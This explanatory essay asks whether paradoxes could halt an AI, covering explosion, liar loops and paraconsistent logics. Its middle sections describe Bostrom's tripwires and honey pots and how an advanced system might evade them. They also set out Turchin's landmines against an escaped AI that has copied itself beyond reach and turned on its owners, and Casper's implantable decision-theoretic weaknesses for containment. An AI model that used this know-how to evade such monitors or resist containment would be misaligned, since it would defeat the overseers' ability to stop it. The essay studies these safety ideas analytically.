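# Can contradictions still stop an AI system that has learned to tolerate inconsistency?

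## How a contradiction might stop a reasoning system

A contradiction is a statement together with its denial, or anything that entails both. "The shop is open and the shop is not open" is a contradiction, and so is a pair of opening rules that jointly imply it, even if each rule looks harmless on its own. In classical logic, the kind taught in introductory courses, every statement follows from a contradiction. Some writers on the control of advanced AI therefore propose stopping a dangerous system by giving it a contradiction that its reasoning cannot get past.

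Such a device would be a kind of tripwire, a mechanism meant to stop an AI system or raise an alarm when a set condition is met. Tripwires are discussed in the literature largely because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about how people could keep control of an AI far more able than any human. Bostrom divides the possible methods into motivation selection, or giving the system goals that suit people, and capability control, or limiting what it can do whatever its goals are. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists his methods of capability control in a table: boxing (cutting the system off from the world), incentives, stunting (poor hardware or poor data) and tripwires.

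John Danaher, summarising the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), groups tripwires by what they monitor. Behavioural tripwires are detectors around a boxed system that pick up actions such as an attempted radio transmission. Ability tripwires are regular tests that trigger a shutdown if a skill improves too fast or nears a threshold. Content tripwires monitor the system's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as a shift in how it represents its final goals. Bostrom thought all of these useful during development and alongside other methods, but expected that an advanced system might evade them and that developers might lose patience with an alarm that kept interrupting their work. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, adds that the tests should run without the system's knowledge, perhaps with "honey pots", which are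 bait to make an ill-disposed system reveal itself.

In every one of these designs the detector and the off switch are separate parts. A paradox that froze the system would be both at once, which is much of its appeal. (Policy writers also use the word for something else: for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) a tripwire is a level of capability at which a commitment takes effect. That is a line in a policy, where Bostrom's tripwire is a piece of machinery.)

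A paradox is apparently sound reasoning that leads from apparently acceptable premises to a contradiction or an absurd conclusion. Norton's university course notes, *Paradoxes*, give the example of HAL, a robot on a space station that repairs exactly those robots that do not repair themselves. If HAL repairs itself, it is not one of the robots HAL repairs, so it does not repair itself. If it does not repair itself, it is one of them, so it does. Each step is valid, but Norton rejects the description because no robot could fit it, just as no shape could be both round and square.

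The difference between a paradox and a bare contradiction matters if the aim is to stop a reasoning system. Even a crude filter can catch a sentence followed by its own negation. A paradox leads to a contradiction through steps that the system would accept one at a time, so the system has to work out which premise to drop.

A contradiction might stop a reasoning system in three ways. The system might be able to derive any statement, its computation might never end, or its goals might rule out every action.

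### Explosion

In logic, "explosion" is the rule that a contradiction entails every statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces the usual proof to the twelfth-century logician William of Soissons, though it is now named after the American philosopher C. I. Lewis. Nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed the rule, and it became standard only when logic became mathematical in the late nineteenth century.

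The proof is very short. Suppose a household assistant program holds two calendar entries that conflict, one typed in by each of two people.

1. The dentist's appointment is on Tuesday. (First entry.)
2. The dentist's appointment is not on Tuesday. (Second entry.)
3. The appointment is on Tuesday, or the house is on fire. (From line 1: an "or" statement is true as soon as one of its halves is.)
4. The house is on fire. (From lines 2 and 3: one half of the "or" is false, so the other must be true.)

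Given both A and not-A, we can infer "A or B" from A, and then infer B from "A or B" and not-A. B can be any statement, so the same steps also prove "the house is not on fire".

A second argument reaches the same result without a step-by-step derivation. On the classical account, an inference is valid when no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. No possible situation makes both A and not-A true, so the inference from A and not-A to B has no counterexample and counts as valid. To avoid explosion, a logic has to reject some part of each argument, and some logics do.

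Here, a "belief" is just a sentence that a system stores and acts on. A set of beliefs is called trivial if it contains every statement. A trivial set can't guide choices, because it gives no basis for distinguishing one option from another. In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle made this point against people who claimed to hold that everything is both so and not so. He asked why such a person walks to Megara instead of staying at home, and why they don't walk into a well or over a precipice. He concluded that the person evidently judges falling in to be worse than not falling in, and so does not judge all things alike.

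A machine with trivial beliefs would be in a state that Aristotle thought no person was ever in, but it would not necessarily stop acting. Suppose a program works through a list of possible actions and carries out the first one it can prove safe. After an explosion it can prove every action safe, so it carries out whichever is at the top of the list. A program that refuses any action it can prove dangerous would do nothing, because the same beliefs let it prove every action dangerous. In both cases the system's beliefs no longer guide its choices, and whether it stops or acts anyway depends on an earlier design decision, probably made without paradoxes in mind.

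Explosion concerns everything that follows from an inconsistent set of beliefs, but a program derives only some of those consequences, one line at a time. If it never adds "or the house is on fire" to a calendar entry, it won't go on to conclude that the house is on fire. In practice, the danger is more that individual answers will be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that large databases often pick up inconsistent entries through typing mistakes or multiple sources, and that a theorem prover working over them can return spurious answers to queries.

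### A computation that never ends

The best-known paradox of truth is the liar: "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are again as it describes, so it is true. A program that tries to settle the sentence's truth value by recalculating it repeatedly gets true, false, true, false and so on. Lecture slides from the University of New Mexico's *Paradox and the Philosophical Computer* (2024) plot this as a value that changes over time.

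At least one real machine has done something like this. Futility Closet's *Working Smarter* (2019) says that two Harvard undergraduates, William Burkhart and Theodore Kalin, spent about $150 in 1947 on a device to do their logic homework. It could handle problems with up to twelve terms. Martin Gardner's 1958 history of logic machines reported that certain paradoxes made it oscillate rapidly between true and false. Kalin had written that "it makes a hell of a racket" when he described one case in a letter to Burkhart.

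In pseudocode the liar looks like this:

```
value = true
repeat forever:
    new_value = not value
    if new_value == value: return value
    value = new_value
```

The loop ends only when two successive values agree, and they never do. Here is the same program with a limit:

```
value = true
repeat 1000 times:
    new_value = not value
    if new_value == value: return value
    value = new_value
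return "no stable value"
```

After a thousand rounds, the program ends the attempt, returns a message and is free for other work. The limit only counts rounds and includes no theory of truth or means of recognising a paradox.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Alfonseca and colleagues build on that theorem to argue that no procedure could decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. Neither result rules out a time limit, which stops a computation without having to predict whether it would halt on its own. But the limit also cuts off calculations that would have finished on round 1,001, so the message "no stable value" means only that none has been found yet. If the limit is too low, the system will stop before solving hard problems, and if it is too high,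 the system will waste time on impossible ones.

The oscillation also occurs only if there are just two truth values. If a sentence can have any truth value v between 0 and 1, and "not" turns v into 1 − v, then the liar sentence requires that v = 1 − v, which is satisfied when v is one half.

### Deadlock between goals

A system can also get stuck even when its beliefs are consistent. Suppose it has two absolute rules, never to reveal a patient's records and never to withhold information from a doctor in an emergency. If a doctor asks for the records in an emergency, the system can correctly believe that every option breaks a rule, and no contradiction follows from that belief. The conflict is in what the rules require it to do. If its program allows only actions that break no rule, it has no permitted action.

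The designer again decides what happens next. A program with no instruction for an empty list of options may crash or wait, but most of the obvious repairs are simple. The designer can rank the rules so that one overrides another, assign a penalty to each violation and have the program take the least bad option, or name a default such as calling a human. A system that scores its options instead of forbidding them never ends up with an empty list. At worst, two options tie and it chooses between them at random.

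### The idea in fiction

Stories about machines that break down over a paradox date back to at least the 1940s. In Isaac Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), a robot that must not harm humans finds that lying, telling the truth and staying silent would all hurt someone, and its mind gives way under this deadlock between goals. Gordon R. Dickson's "The Monkey Wrench" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, August 1951) instead shows endless computation. Schlock Value's *Monkey Wrench* (2019), a blog review, describes how a lawyer visiting a weather station on Venus bets that he can break its supposedly infallible computer. He tells it to reject what he is saying because "all the statements I make are incorrect". The computer is built to use more of its circuits as a problem gets harder, so the paradox takes all of them, including those that keep the station warm, and the story ends with both men facing death by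 cold. The reviewer observes that anyone today would kill the process or reboot. Television made the idea a cliché. Sheidlower (2001), in *Does not compute*, reports that the catchphrase of that name came from the 1964 comedy *My Living Doll*. By Schlock Value's count, Captain Kirk of *Star Trek* talked computers to destruction seven times. In the *Doctor Who* story "The Green Death", the computer only pretends to struggle with the liar paradox while it summons security.

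### Language models and reasoning models

The computers in those stories reason by applying rules to stored statements, but the AI systems that most people now use are language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model gives high probability to the tokens that came next in a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning model is a language model also trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

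No step in this procedure corresponds to line 4 of the proof of explosion. The model has no list of beliefs to which it must add everything that logically follows from them. If both calendar entries appear in its input, they shift the probabilities of what comes next, as any other text would, perhaps towards "Tuesday" or towards a question about which entry is right. "The house is on fire" remains an improbable continuation. The probabilities still add up to one, and the model still produces a next token. A model can recite the proof of explosion, because many textbooks print it, without applying the rule in its own calculations.

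The liar paradox cannot hang the calculation of a single token either, because that calculation takes a fixed number of steps for a text of a given length. A paradox might lead a reasoning model to keep writing without settling on an answer, but the developer's cap on reply length would then stop it, as the counter does in the pseudocode. A model given conflicting instructions also always produces some continuation, though it may be a bad one.

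A language model may still miss contradictions or write nonsense about them. And if an AI system also passes questions to a classical theorem prover, explosion applies again, because the prover can derive any statement from contradictory premises.

### Breaking and signalling tripwires

The household assistant could respond to the conflicting calendar entries in four ways. It could break, either by crashing or by falsely announcing a fire. It could ignore the conflict and go by whichever entry it read last. It could work around the conflict by keeping every possible day free. Or it could report the conflict and ask which entry is right.

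A breaking tripwire relies on the contradiction itself to disable the system's reasoning, so it works only with the first of these four responses, and only if the system breaks in a way that leaves it harmless. The system's designers must have left out the counter, the ranking of rules and any way of containing a contradiction. A signalling tripwire requires much less. Someone observes how the system responds to a contradiction, and then a person, a monitoring program or a power switch stops it. The two versions of the liar program show the difference. The first gets stuck and sends no signal. The second keeps running but returns "no stable value", and an operator can arrange for that message to cut the power. An operator could also plant a contradiction on purpose, much as Bostrom's honey pots plant bait. This approach depends on being able to observe the response, and a system that quietly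 goes by the last entry it read may give a monitor nothing to detect.

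## The case for stopping an advanced AI with paradoxes

The household assistant's owners can switch it off. Writers who propose paradoxes as a weapon have a worse situation in mind, in which an AI system has escaped its developers, copied itself onto computers that nobody can find and stopped taking orders. A signalling tripwire is little use by then, because nobody can act on the signal. But the system presumably still reads, so people can still reach it with text.

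Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophic risks, builds on that last point in *Message to any future AI* (2017). He assumes that an AI trying to improve itself will read whatever people have written about self-improving AI, so a text on the open internet would reach it, whoever built it and whatever its goals. Publishing the text costs almost nothing and doesn't require persuading the developers to install anything. These are serious advantages if the first dangerous system could come from a careless or hostile group, which might not install an off switch.

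### Philosophical landmines

Most of Turchin's message is persuasion. He argues to the AI that living humans may turn out to be useful to it, and that someone may be running it in a simulation to see how it treats its creators. "Philosophical landmines" are for an AI that these arguments leave unmoved. They are problems that he takes to be unsolvable, and he hopes that an AI that comes across them will "halt" while trying to solve them. (*Philosophical Landmines*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, used the phrase for topics that stop people thinking.)

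Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, describes three ways a landmine might work. It might take infinitely long to consider, make the outcome of every action uncertain, or imply that no action changes total expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

Buridan's ass is a donkey standing exactly halfway between two equal piles of hay. It has no reason to prefer either pile, so it starves. An AI that acts only when one option beats all the others would get stuck in the same way. The donkey's beliefs are true and consistent, but it lacks a rule for breaking ties, such as tossing a coin.

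The is–ought problem, which goes back to the philosopher David Hume, is that facts about the world do not by themselves settle what anyone ought to do. Turchin's 2017 list includes the related problem that an AI's final goal serves no further goal, so there is no real need for paperclips or whatever else the AI is trying to produce. An AI that refused to act until it had derived its goal from the facts would never act. But an AI can pursue a goal without deriving it first, just as a chess program makes moves without establishing that winning matters.

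The "Gödelian" problems come from the logician Kurt Gödel. In 1931 he proved that if a consistent formal system includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, then some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted in it. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI that required that proof before trusting its conclusions could search forever. This example is the closest to formal logic, but Gödel's theorems are about systems free of contradictions. A time limit would also end the search, as it ended the liar program.

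Turchin's fourth example is the "unchangeable utility of the multiverse". If everything possible exists, then every event, good or bad, happens somewhere, and the total value of everything is the same whatever the AI does. An AI whose goals concern only its own surroundings can ignore this. An AI whose goals depend on the total would value all its options equally, but it would not necessarily stop. Like the program with trivial beliefs, it would do whatever its tie-breaking rule picked.

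The 2017 list has sixteen entries. Several are questions that nobody can answer at present, such as why anything exists, what felt experience is and how many layers of simulation surround the AI. Others offer the AI a reason to retire. One proposes that it rewrite its own code to award itself the highest possible utility, store that utility as a symbol and stop. The fifteenth entry is the question of which thought would stop the AI, and the sixteenth is the number 42. Turchin calls landmines "complex logical paradoxes", but the entries are hard or ill-posed questions, and none pairs a statement with its denial. Most of them would stop only a system that had to answer them before doing anything else.

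### A last line of defence

Turchin's 2021 paper proposes layers of safety like those of a nuclear power station, rather than relying on landmines. The first layer is a safe design. The second limits the AI's abilities and tries to catch a "treacherous turn", when the AI starts working against its owners. The third isolates it from the outside world, and the fourth is for an AI that has already escaped. He compares this fourth layer to the exclusion zone around a power station and the iodine tablets given to people nearby, with the difference that contamination fades over time while an escaped AI gathers resources.

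Landmines belong to the fourth layer. They are one kind of "informational bomb", which is data that would shut down any AI that took it in. Another kind is a string of characters that triggers a switch hidden in the AI's code. The switch looks more dependable but, unlike a landmine, it needs the developers' cooperation.

Turchin wrote in 2017 that landmines might destroy an AI but would not help anyone control it. Short of destroying it, they could serve only as a threat. Above the list, he warned benevolent systems to skip it, because any AI can read a public text. If landmines worked, a well-behaved system that ignored the warning would halt too.

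He justifies including such weak measures by calculating their combined chance of failure. If thirty measures each have a 90% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all thirty fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. That figure depends on independence, but an AI that sees through one landmine will probably see through the next, and the same ability would help it against the walls and the monitors.

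Turchin's own verdict is less hopeful than the 4% figure. He thinks the layers together could well hold an AI of about human ability but might not hold a superintelligence. He expects that a system equal to more than a thousand people working together would break most of the layers, and he says that confinement will eventually fail. He therefore recommends using the most capable systems only a limited number of times. In 2017 he put the chance that his message, or a more sophisticated one, would make an unsafe AI safer at around 1%. That estimate covers all the persuasion as well as the landmines, for which he gave no separate figure.

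### Breakers, stoppers and distorters

All of Turchin's landmines are meant to make an AI halt or slow down. Justin Shovelain, who has written on strategy for existential risks, distinguishes three effects a philosophical problem might have on an AI. A "breaker" damages the AI, a "stopper" leaves it stuck, and a "distorter" makes it change its answer, perhaps at random, to a question it had already settled, such as what its goals are. In each case, the AI has trouble anticipating the problem.

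Shovelain's example of a breaker is a logical contradiction, which he says applies to some symbolic AIs, systems that reason by applying rules to stored statements. His stopper is an inability to generalise from examples. His distorter is a mesa-optimiser, an inner process that develops during training and may pursue goals of its own. The only logical contradiction among his examples therefore threatens the kind of computer that Captain Kirk defeated by argument, and Shovelain does not extend it to AI in general.

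He sees an opportunity in problems that humans have overcome but an AI has not. If an AI must solve one of them to become superintelligent, developers can leave it unsolved as a barrier. They could also design an AI to run into one if it starts improving itself without supervision.

The same problem can be both a stopper and a distorter. Shovelain's example is an AI that gets stuck in its attempts to generalise and falls back on evolution, which means trying out variations and keeping whatever does well. It might end up with different goals. That would be worse than a paradox with no effect, because the people who planted it would face a running system whose goals nobody had examined.

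Shovelain proposes that developers first build an AI whose goals match their intentions. They would then remove the distorters that do not also act as barriers, followed by the distorters that do. They would remove the remaining breakers and stoppers last, so that some barriers stay in place until the AI's goals are secure.

Humans are general intelligences, and many of them know the liar paradox and still get on with their day, like Aristotle's man who walks to Megara. Their example counts against the idea that every general intelligence eventually meets a logical dead end that paralyses it, which would make it unnecessary to plant any. Anyone who expects a paradox to paralyse a machine has to explain what the machine lacks that lets people put such a question aside.

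### Achilles heels

Stephen Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, does not need a dead end that stops every intelligence. (AGI and ASI stand for artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence.) He looks for weaknesses that particular systems might have, and calls such a weakness an Achilles heel if it has four properties:

- Implantability: developers can introduce it through design or training.
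- Stability: it stays in the system over time.
- Impairment: it causes failures in niche situations.
- Subtlety: it does little or no harm to performance in typical situations.

Casper's hypothesis is that even a superintelligent system could have weaknesses of this kind. In *The Achilles Heel Hypothesis for AI*, a post that accompanied the paper, he complained that people too easily imagine a superintelligence as something humans can never outsmart. A system can have an excellent record on ordinary tasks and still fail every time in a situation that someone has to construct on purpose. Casper says the hypothesis would be false if people could rarely or never build systems at or above human level with such flaws.

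His examples come from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In one, an agent follows causal decision theory, which recommends the action that would cause the best results. A predictor that has read the agent's source code offers it a game with two boxes. Before each round, the predictor puts −$1 in the box it expects the agent to take and $3 in the other. The agent can decline to play.

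Let p be the probability, in the agent's view, that the predictor expects it to take Box A. Then the boxes seem to be worth:

- Box A: −1 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 4p dollars
- Box B: 3 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 4p − 1 dollars

These two values always add up to $2, so at least one box always seems to be worth $1 or more. The agent takes the box that looks better, loses $1 because the predictor foresaw the choice, and plays again. Its beliefs are consistent, but it goes wrong by treating the contents of the boxes as unconnected to its choice. It reasons that choosing now cannot affect what the predictor did earlier. Casper suggests that training could push a system towards this reasoning by repeatedly comparing what the system won with what it would have won by choosing differently.

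The other dilemma is a version of the two-envelope problem. Two envelopes each hold at least $8, and one holds twice as much as the other. The agent picks one at random and, before opening it, may pay $1 to switch. Call the amount in its envelope X. The other envelope holds either 2X or X/2, and if each is equally likely, its average value is

½ × 2X + ½ × X/2 = 5X/4.

Since X is at least 8, the other envelope seems to be worth at least $2 more, so paying the $1 fee to switch seems worthwhile. Once the agent has switched, the same calculation implies that it should pay another dollar to switch back.

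The mistake is to treat the two possibilities as equally likely whatever X is. An envelope with $10 in it has to be the smaller one, because the other cannot hold $5. An agent that starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible amounts, can take this into account. The paradox would fool Casper's agent because it avoids priors unless something more than its own judgement supports them. He thinks developers could encourage this habit by teaching a system from statistics textbooks that avoid such priors.

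### A real contradiction, as a side effect

The agent with the envelopes could also reason that, because it picked at random, neither envelope is better and switching is not worth a dollar. If it accepts both arguments, it believes both that switching is worth a dollar and that it is not. Casper says that humans often handle inconsistencies well but that it is uncertain how AI systems would handle them. He thinks "pathological behavior" is a plausible result.

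As an example he gives a formal system with two ordinary rules, which produce explosion by a different route from the calendar proof.

1. Switching is worth the fee. (From the calculation.)
2. If grass is green, switching is worth the fee. (From line 1: in classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its second half is.)
3. If switching is not worth the fee, grass is not green. (Line 2 turned round.)
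4. Switching is not worth the fee. (From the symmetry argument.)
5. Grass is not green. (From lines 3 and 4.)

Any other statement could replace the one about grass. Casper does not test whether an actual AI system would reason this way. He lists logical inconsistency among the "spillovers", the failures that an implanted weakness might cause when nobody is attacking the system, and does not propose it as a way to stop an AI. Although the paper is about defeating a superintelligence through its reasoning, this unwanted side effect is its only case of an agent that might really come to hold contradictory beliefs.

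Another of his dilemmas more closely resembles the computer that runs forever. An agent owns a store of utility that doubles at every step, but it loses a fixed amount at each step to maintain the store. At each step it can collect everything or wait. Waiting always looks better, so an agent that assumes an endless future never collects. Each comparison is correct, but by always waiting the agent gains nothing and loses a great deal to maintenance, though it never stops working.

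### Which weaknesses would help to contain an AI

Casper surveys nine weaknesses and marks three as having potential for containment. The first is corrigibility, meaning that a system does not resist people who want to correct it or turn it off. The second is a system's belief that it may be in a simulation whose operators will shut it down if it misbehaves, which is similar to what Turchin hoped to suggest. Neither involves a paradox, and a system with either of them keeps working. The third is a family of traps that exploit how a system reasons about proofs of its own actions. Casper stresses that the contradictions in these traps are only hypothetical.

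The other six make a system accept bad bets. He says these might still help if losing the bet meant giving up something the system needed to cause harm, such as resources. But he objects that a bet works only if the system follows the bet's rules, and a powerful agent could simply take the money in the boxes. He thinks building in an incentive to follow the rules would be simpler than giving the system good goals in general, but still a significant problem.

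His other objection is that a bribe would work too. The agent that chases an infinite payoff gives up its resources because it expects a reward, so its operators could offer it a real reward for giving them up. He adds that a system might overcome some of these weaknesses by learning about them, perhaps from his paper.

### Do developers solve these problems anyway?

One reply to Shovelain is that developers will solve most philosophical problems by default as they build systems that work. Philosophers have long asked how a symbol such as the word "dog" becomes connected to actual dogs. Image classifiers now make part of that connection well enough to be useful, and engineers achieved this with better networks, faster hardware and more data, without first settling the philosophical debate. On this view, a real landmine would have to be a dangerous problem that developers can build working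 systems without ever solving.

The reply works well against Turchin's examples. The maker of a delivery robot will face the problem of Buridan's ass the first time two routes are equally long. Developers give a system its goals through programming or training, so it does not have to derive them from facts. Theorem provers already need time limits because many searches fail for reasons unrelated to Gödel. A delivery robot does not need to know the value of the multiverse, which practical work is less likely to settle.

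Image classifiers are a poor example for the reply, however. Casper points out that attackers have designed inputs that make vision systems, language systems and agents trained through rewards fail. A classifier may label almost every ordinary photograph correctly and still mislabel one that somebody has altered to fool it. Practical work tends to remove the failures that people encounter. An Achilles heel could survive this work because it is subtle, so the failure hardly ever appears.

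A paradox meant as a weapon has to be unfamiliar. Turchin's list is on the web, where developers gather training text, and any user can paste it into a chatbot. If the list made a system freeze, its developers would discover the fault early and fix it. A secret paradox avoids this problem, but its inventors could test it only on systems they had access to. They would have to use it on an escaped superintelligence without having seen it work on anything as capable.

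## The case that contradictions can be contained: logics without explosion

In 1939 Ludwig Wittgenstein lectured at Cambridge on the foundations of mathematics, and Alan Turing, who attended, argued with him about whether a contradiction does any harm. A blog post, *La discussion sur la contradiction et le paradoxe entre Turing et Wittgenstein* (2020), reprints passages from the published lectures. Wittgenstein thought it odd that the liar paradox had ever puzzled anyone. He said that if a man says "I am lying", his listeners can infer that he isn't, then that he is, and so on, but nothing comes of it. Turing replied that people usually take a contradiction as a sign that they have done something wrong, but here they can't find the mistake. Wittgenstein said there was no mistake. He answered the worry that everything follows from a contradiction with a simple rule, "don't draw any conclusions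 from a contradiction".

Turing thought a contradiction would do harm when somebody applied the mathematics, because a bridge might fall down. He thought nobody could safely rely on a system of calculation without knowing that it contained no hidden contradiction. His example was Gottlob Frege's logic, in which Bertrand Russell had found a contradiction by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Turing said that someone who learned to multiply in Frege's symbols could use Russell's paradox to get a wrong answer. Wittgenstein accepted only two explanations for a fallen bridge, a wrong law of physics or a mistake in the arithmetic, and he accused Turing of inventing a third, that the system of calculation itself was wrong.

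A hidden contradiction is awkward for Wittgenstein's rule, because people can't avoid drawing conclusions from a contradiction they haven't noticed. Matthíasson (2020), in *Contradictions and falling bridges*, imagines engineers whose long calculations include 12 × 12 = 144 on one line and something equivalent to 12 × 12 ≠ 144 on another. They miss the conflict, derive an arbitrary statement from it and build a bridge that collapses. Matthíasson still defends Wittgenstein. If the engineers' rules forbid that derivation, they have miscalculated, and a careful check will find the error, just as it would find a wrong multiplication. If they instead derive both F = ma and F ≠ ma, the second formula causes the trouble because it is false, and it would do so even without the first.

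This defence needs a set of rules that forbids the derivation. Turing also objected that a person can derive any statement from a contradiction even without the rule of explosion, so such rules are harder to write than Wittgenstein suggested. The proof about the dentist's appointment, for example, uses two ordinary rules about "or" instead of explosion, and anyone who keeps both can still get from the conflicting calendar entries to a house fire. *Paraconsistency*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, likewise warns that removing explosion from classical logic isn't enough, and that some other rule has to go as well.

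### Contradictory but not trivial

A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction in it does not entail every statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Russian logicians Vasil'év and Orlov published early versions in about 1910 and in 1929, before the Cambridge lectures, but hardly anyone noticed. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski developed the first full formal system in 1948, and Newton da Costa and others in South America worked independently on such logics in the following decades.

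In *A Taxonomy of C-systems*, Carnielli and Marcos distinguish contradictory theories from trivial ones, which contain every statement. There is little reason to make this distinction in classical logic, where every contradictory theory is trivial. Da Costa thought mathematicians should worry about triviality, and proposed accepting any mathematical theory that isn't trivial.

Niels Bohr's model of the atom was inconsistent, but physicists did not use it to prove arbitrary claims about electrons. The model assumed that an electron circles the nucleus without giving off energy. It also relied on Maxwell's equations, which imply that an electron moving in a circle does give off energy.

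Alama (2013), in *A machine-assisted view of paraconsistency*, addressed the suspicion that paraconsistent logics only work by some trick with the word "not" by giving the axioms of one of da Costa's logics to ordinary automated reasoning software. The software found very simple structures that satisfy all the axioms and in which a contradiction does not entail everything. This shows that the axioms don't bring explosion back in by another route, though, as Alama admits, it can't refute someone who thinks that such structures have nothing to do with good reasoning.

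### The Logic of Paradox

Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox (1979), or LP, is one of the simplest paraconsistent logics. Classical logic gives every statement one of two values, true or false. LP has three: true only (t), false only (f) and both true and false (b). "Not" swaps t and f and leaves b alone:

| A | not-A |
|---|---|
| t | f |
| b | b |
| f | t |

For "and" and "or", it helps to put the values in order, with f lowest, b in the middle and t highest. "A and B" takes the lower of the two values:

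| A and B | B is t | B is b | B is f |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A is t** | t | b | f |
| **A is b** | b | b | f |
| **A is f** | f | f | f |

"A or B" takes the higher:

| A or B | B is t | B is b | B is f |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A is t** | t | t | t |
| **A is b** | t | b | b |
| **A is f** | t | b | f |

Logicians call the acceptable values "designated". In LP these are t and b, since a statement with either value is at least true. An inference is valid if its conclusion has a designated value whenever all its premises do.

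To refute explosion, then, we need only one assignment that makes A and not-A acceptable and B unacceptable. Let A be b and B be f. Then not-A is also b, so both premises are acceptable and the conclusion is not. With the dentist's appointment as A and the house fire as B, the four lines of the proof come out like this:

| Line | Value |
|---|---|
| 1. The appointment is on Tuesday. | b |
| 2. The appointment is not on Tuesday. | b |
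| 3. The appointment is on Tuesday, or the house is on fire. | b |
| 4. The house is on fire. | f |

The step to line 4 fails in LP. The reason for that step was that one half of the "or" is false, so the other half must be true. But in LP the first half can be both true and false, and its being true is enough to make line 3 true even if the house is not on fire.

The second classical argument for explosion is that no possible situation makes A and not-A true together. LP answers it by adding situations that do. This answer depends on which values count as acceptable as much as on the truth tables. Jan Łukasiewicz and Stephen Kleene had already used essentially the same tables, with a middle value that meant "neither true nor false". If the middle value is not acceptable, A and not-A are never acceptable at the same time, so explosion has no counterexample and is valid again.

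LP also keeps the law that a statement and its denial are not both true, written "not (A and not-A)". If A has the value b, then "A and not-A" also has the value b, and so does its denial. The law always has an acceptable value, even when the contradiction it denies has one too.

### Belnap's four values

In *How a Computer Should Think*, first published in 1977, the American logician Nuel Belnap recommends a four-valued logic as a tool for reasoning. The values record what a computer has been told about a statement: that it is true, that it is false, both, or neither. A computer can receive a report and its denial without there being any contradiction in the world.

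Suppose that Ada and Ben share the household assistant and have entered these reports:

| Statement | Ada | Ben | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dentist's appointment is on Tuesday. | yes | no | both |
| The plumber is coming on Tuesday. | yes | | told true |
| The bins go out on Tuesday. | | no | told false |
| The house is on fire. | | | neither |

Each value amounts to two separate marks, one for "somebody said yes" and one for "somebody said no". "Not" swaps the marks. "A and B" gets a yes if both parts have a yes, and a no if at least one part has a no. "A or B" gets a yes if at least one part has a yes, and a no if both parts have a no. The assistant can now answer questions:

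| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the plumber coming on Tuesday? | told true |
| Is the dentist's appointment on Tuesday? | both |
| Are the dentist and the plumber both on Tuesday? | both |
| Is at least one of them on Tuesday? | told true |
| Is the house on fire? | neither |

The disagreement about the dentist affects only answers that depend on it. The fourth answer mentions the dentist but is safe because it follows from the plumber's visit alone.

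In the truth table from TPTP's *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic* (TPTP is a library of test problems for automated theorem provers), "both" and "neither" give false when joined by "and" and true when joined by "or". These results follow from the marks. Ben has denied that the appointment is on Tuesday, so he has in effect denied "the appointment is on Tuesday and the house is on fire". Ada has said that it is on Tuesday, so she has in effect said "the appointment is on Tuesday or the house is on fire". Ada's "or" statement is line 3 of the proof and counts as told true, but "the house is on fire" still has the value "neither", so explosion fails at the same step as in LP.

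Answering "both" reports the conflict but doesn't settle what to do on Tuesday. A program that treats "both" as a yes will send Ada to the dentist and ignore Ben. Another part of the system has to decide whether to ask them, trust the more reliable one, or keep the day free.

### Reasoning from consistent subsets

Other paraconsistent systems leave "not" and "or" unchanged and stop conflicting statements from being used together. Jaśkowski's logic treats a body of information as a discussion in which each speaker is consistent but the speakers may disagree. Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor (1970) instead looked for the maximal consistent subsets of a collection of statements, which are consistent selections that would become inconsistent if any other statement from the collection were added.

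Ada and Ben's entries contain four statements: the appointment is on Tuesday, it is not on Tuesday, the plumber is coming on Tuesday, and the bins do not go out on Tuesday. Suppose we add the rule that if the appointment is on Tuesday, Ada needs the car on Tuesday. The resulting set has two maximal consistent subsets. Both include the rule and the statements about the plumber and the bins. One also includes the statement that the appointment is on Tuesday, and the other includes the statement that it is not.

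In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, a statement follows from the whole collection if it follows classically from at least one of these subsets. The assistant can therefore conclude that the plumber is coming and that Ada needs the car. It can also conclude that the appointment is on Tuesday, and that it isn't, but it can't join the two with "and", because no consistent subset contains both. This time the proof of explosion fails because line 3 belongs with the first subset and line 2 with the second, so the assistant can't use them in the same argument.

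A more cautious assistant would accept only what follows from every subset. It would still expect the plumber, but would drop both claims about the dentist and the conclusion about the car. This seems safer for a system that acts on its conclusions, since the generous version can recommend both keeping and not keeping an appointment.

The method has practical problems. Twenty separate disagreements of the same kind produce 2²⁰ subsets, or more than a million. In a rich enough language, no general procedure can tell whether a given subset is consistent. The results also depend on how people enter the information. If Ada had typed "the dentist and the plumber are both on Tuesday" as one statement, any subset that agreed with Ben about the dentist would leave out her whole entry. The cautious assistant would then no longer conclude that the plumber was coming on Tuesday, although nobody had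 disputed the plumber's visit.

Sometimes useful reasoning needs to combine conflicting pieces, provided that it does so carefully. Early calculus used infinitely small numbers that had to be both zero and not zero. To find the rate of change of x², take a tiny step h and calculate

((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h.

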